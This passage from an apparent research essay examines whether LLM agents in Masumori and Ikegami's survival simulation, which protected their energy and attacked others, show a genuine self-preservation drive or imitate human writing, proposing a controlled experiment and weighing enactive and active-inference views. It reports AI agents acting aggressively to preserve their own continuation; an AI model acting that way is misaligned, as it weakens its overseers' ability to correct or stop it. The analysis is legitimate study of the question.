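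### Imitation or the agent's own dynamics?

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. They nevertheless take GPT-4o's response to the game sentence as a sign of a genuine instinct, because the model was less aggressive when told it was playing a game. The result seems to be evidence against such an instinct, since the sentence changed only the kind of story the prompt described, not energy or its consequences.

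The prompt also told agents that they would "die" without energy. The researchers tried alternatives to "kill" and got similar results, but they did not report doing the same for "die". Agents could carry notes forward for only three steps, so they had little chance to learn from experience what happens when they run out of energy.

A better control would vary the words and the consequences separately. Half the agents would read about energy and death, and the other half would see an unnamed, unexplained number. Within each half, reaching zero would stop some agents and have no effect on others. All the agents would need a longer memory and a chance to watch what happens to others that reach zero.

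| Words | What happens at zero | If the agent imitates survival stories | If the agent responds to what keeps it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and death | It stops | Protects the number | Protects the number |
| Energy and death | Nothing | Protects the number | Stops protecting it after seeing that zero is harmless |
| Unnamed number | It stops | Ignores the number | Protects it after seeing others stop |
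| Unnamed number | Nothing | Ignores the number | Ignores the number |

The explanations predict different behaviour in the two middle rows. To test whether the agent is doing more than following a learned rule, the experimenter could then offer a reward that uses up the number and, without warning, double the penalty for moving.

Even an agent that protected the unnamed number might do so because it learned from human writing that stopping is bad. To exclude that, the experimenter would need to repeat the test with a network that was not trained on human text. For Friston's theory, the origin of the behaviour matters less than whether it now keeps the agent within its usual states. A habit learned from stories could do that, just as an inherited reflex does in a fish. Researchers could also test Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about a drive to make the world match a model's predictions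 by running the same four conditions before and after the model learns from its own actions.

### Does anything matter to a machine?

Enactive theorists, who tie the mind to the living body, would not be satisfied by even a clear success in this experiment. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) sets out their argument. A living thing consists of processes that sustain one another and would otherwise break down. It has to rebuild itself continually, so events can be good or bad for it. It can also detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act before it reaches them. These properties give it needs and values of its own. A language model's weights stay intact whether its answers are good or bad, so on this view nothing is at stake for it.

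One reply is that an agent might have something other than a body to maintain. Some enactive researchers want to build robots with habits that sustain themselves through practice, as a morning coffee habit does in people. Such a robot would act to preserve a way of behaving. *The Problem of Meaning* argues that active inference could model these agents, provided they choose actions by expected free energy and do not merely synchronise with their surroundings like coupled pendulums. Critics object that a system that returns to a steady state loses the traces of its history, which living things retain. The paper responds that some systems keep approaching stable patterns without settling into any of them, but acknowledges that nobody seems to have built the models needed to show that active inference can describe such systems.

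*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026), by a philosopher at the University of Bucharest, accepts that language models don't operate under the free energy principle, because they lack a direct connection to the world, but argues that they still acquire part of the human model of the world from text written by people who have that connection. This could explain how a language model with nothing at stake reasons like a starving animal, since a good model of human writing includes what people do when their lives are in danger.

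The argument assumes that systems that behave similarly in similar environments have similar internal models. This is doubtful, since a planner and a lookup table can behave alike. But the survival behaviour requires only that the language model has learned how people write about danger, so it doesn't depend on this assumption.

An engineer could also make a program's persistence depend on its actions by deleting it whenever it fails to earn the cost of its server. That is enough for the test of self-preservation. An enactive theorist could answer that the threat comes from an operator's rule and not from the program's own organisation, and the same is true of the energy rule in Masumori and Ikegami's world. A program whose stored weights decayed unless it kept repairing them would come closer to what the argument requires.
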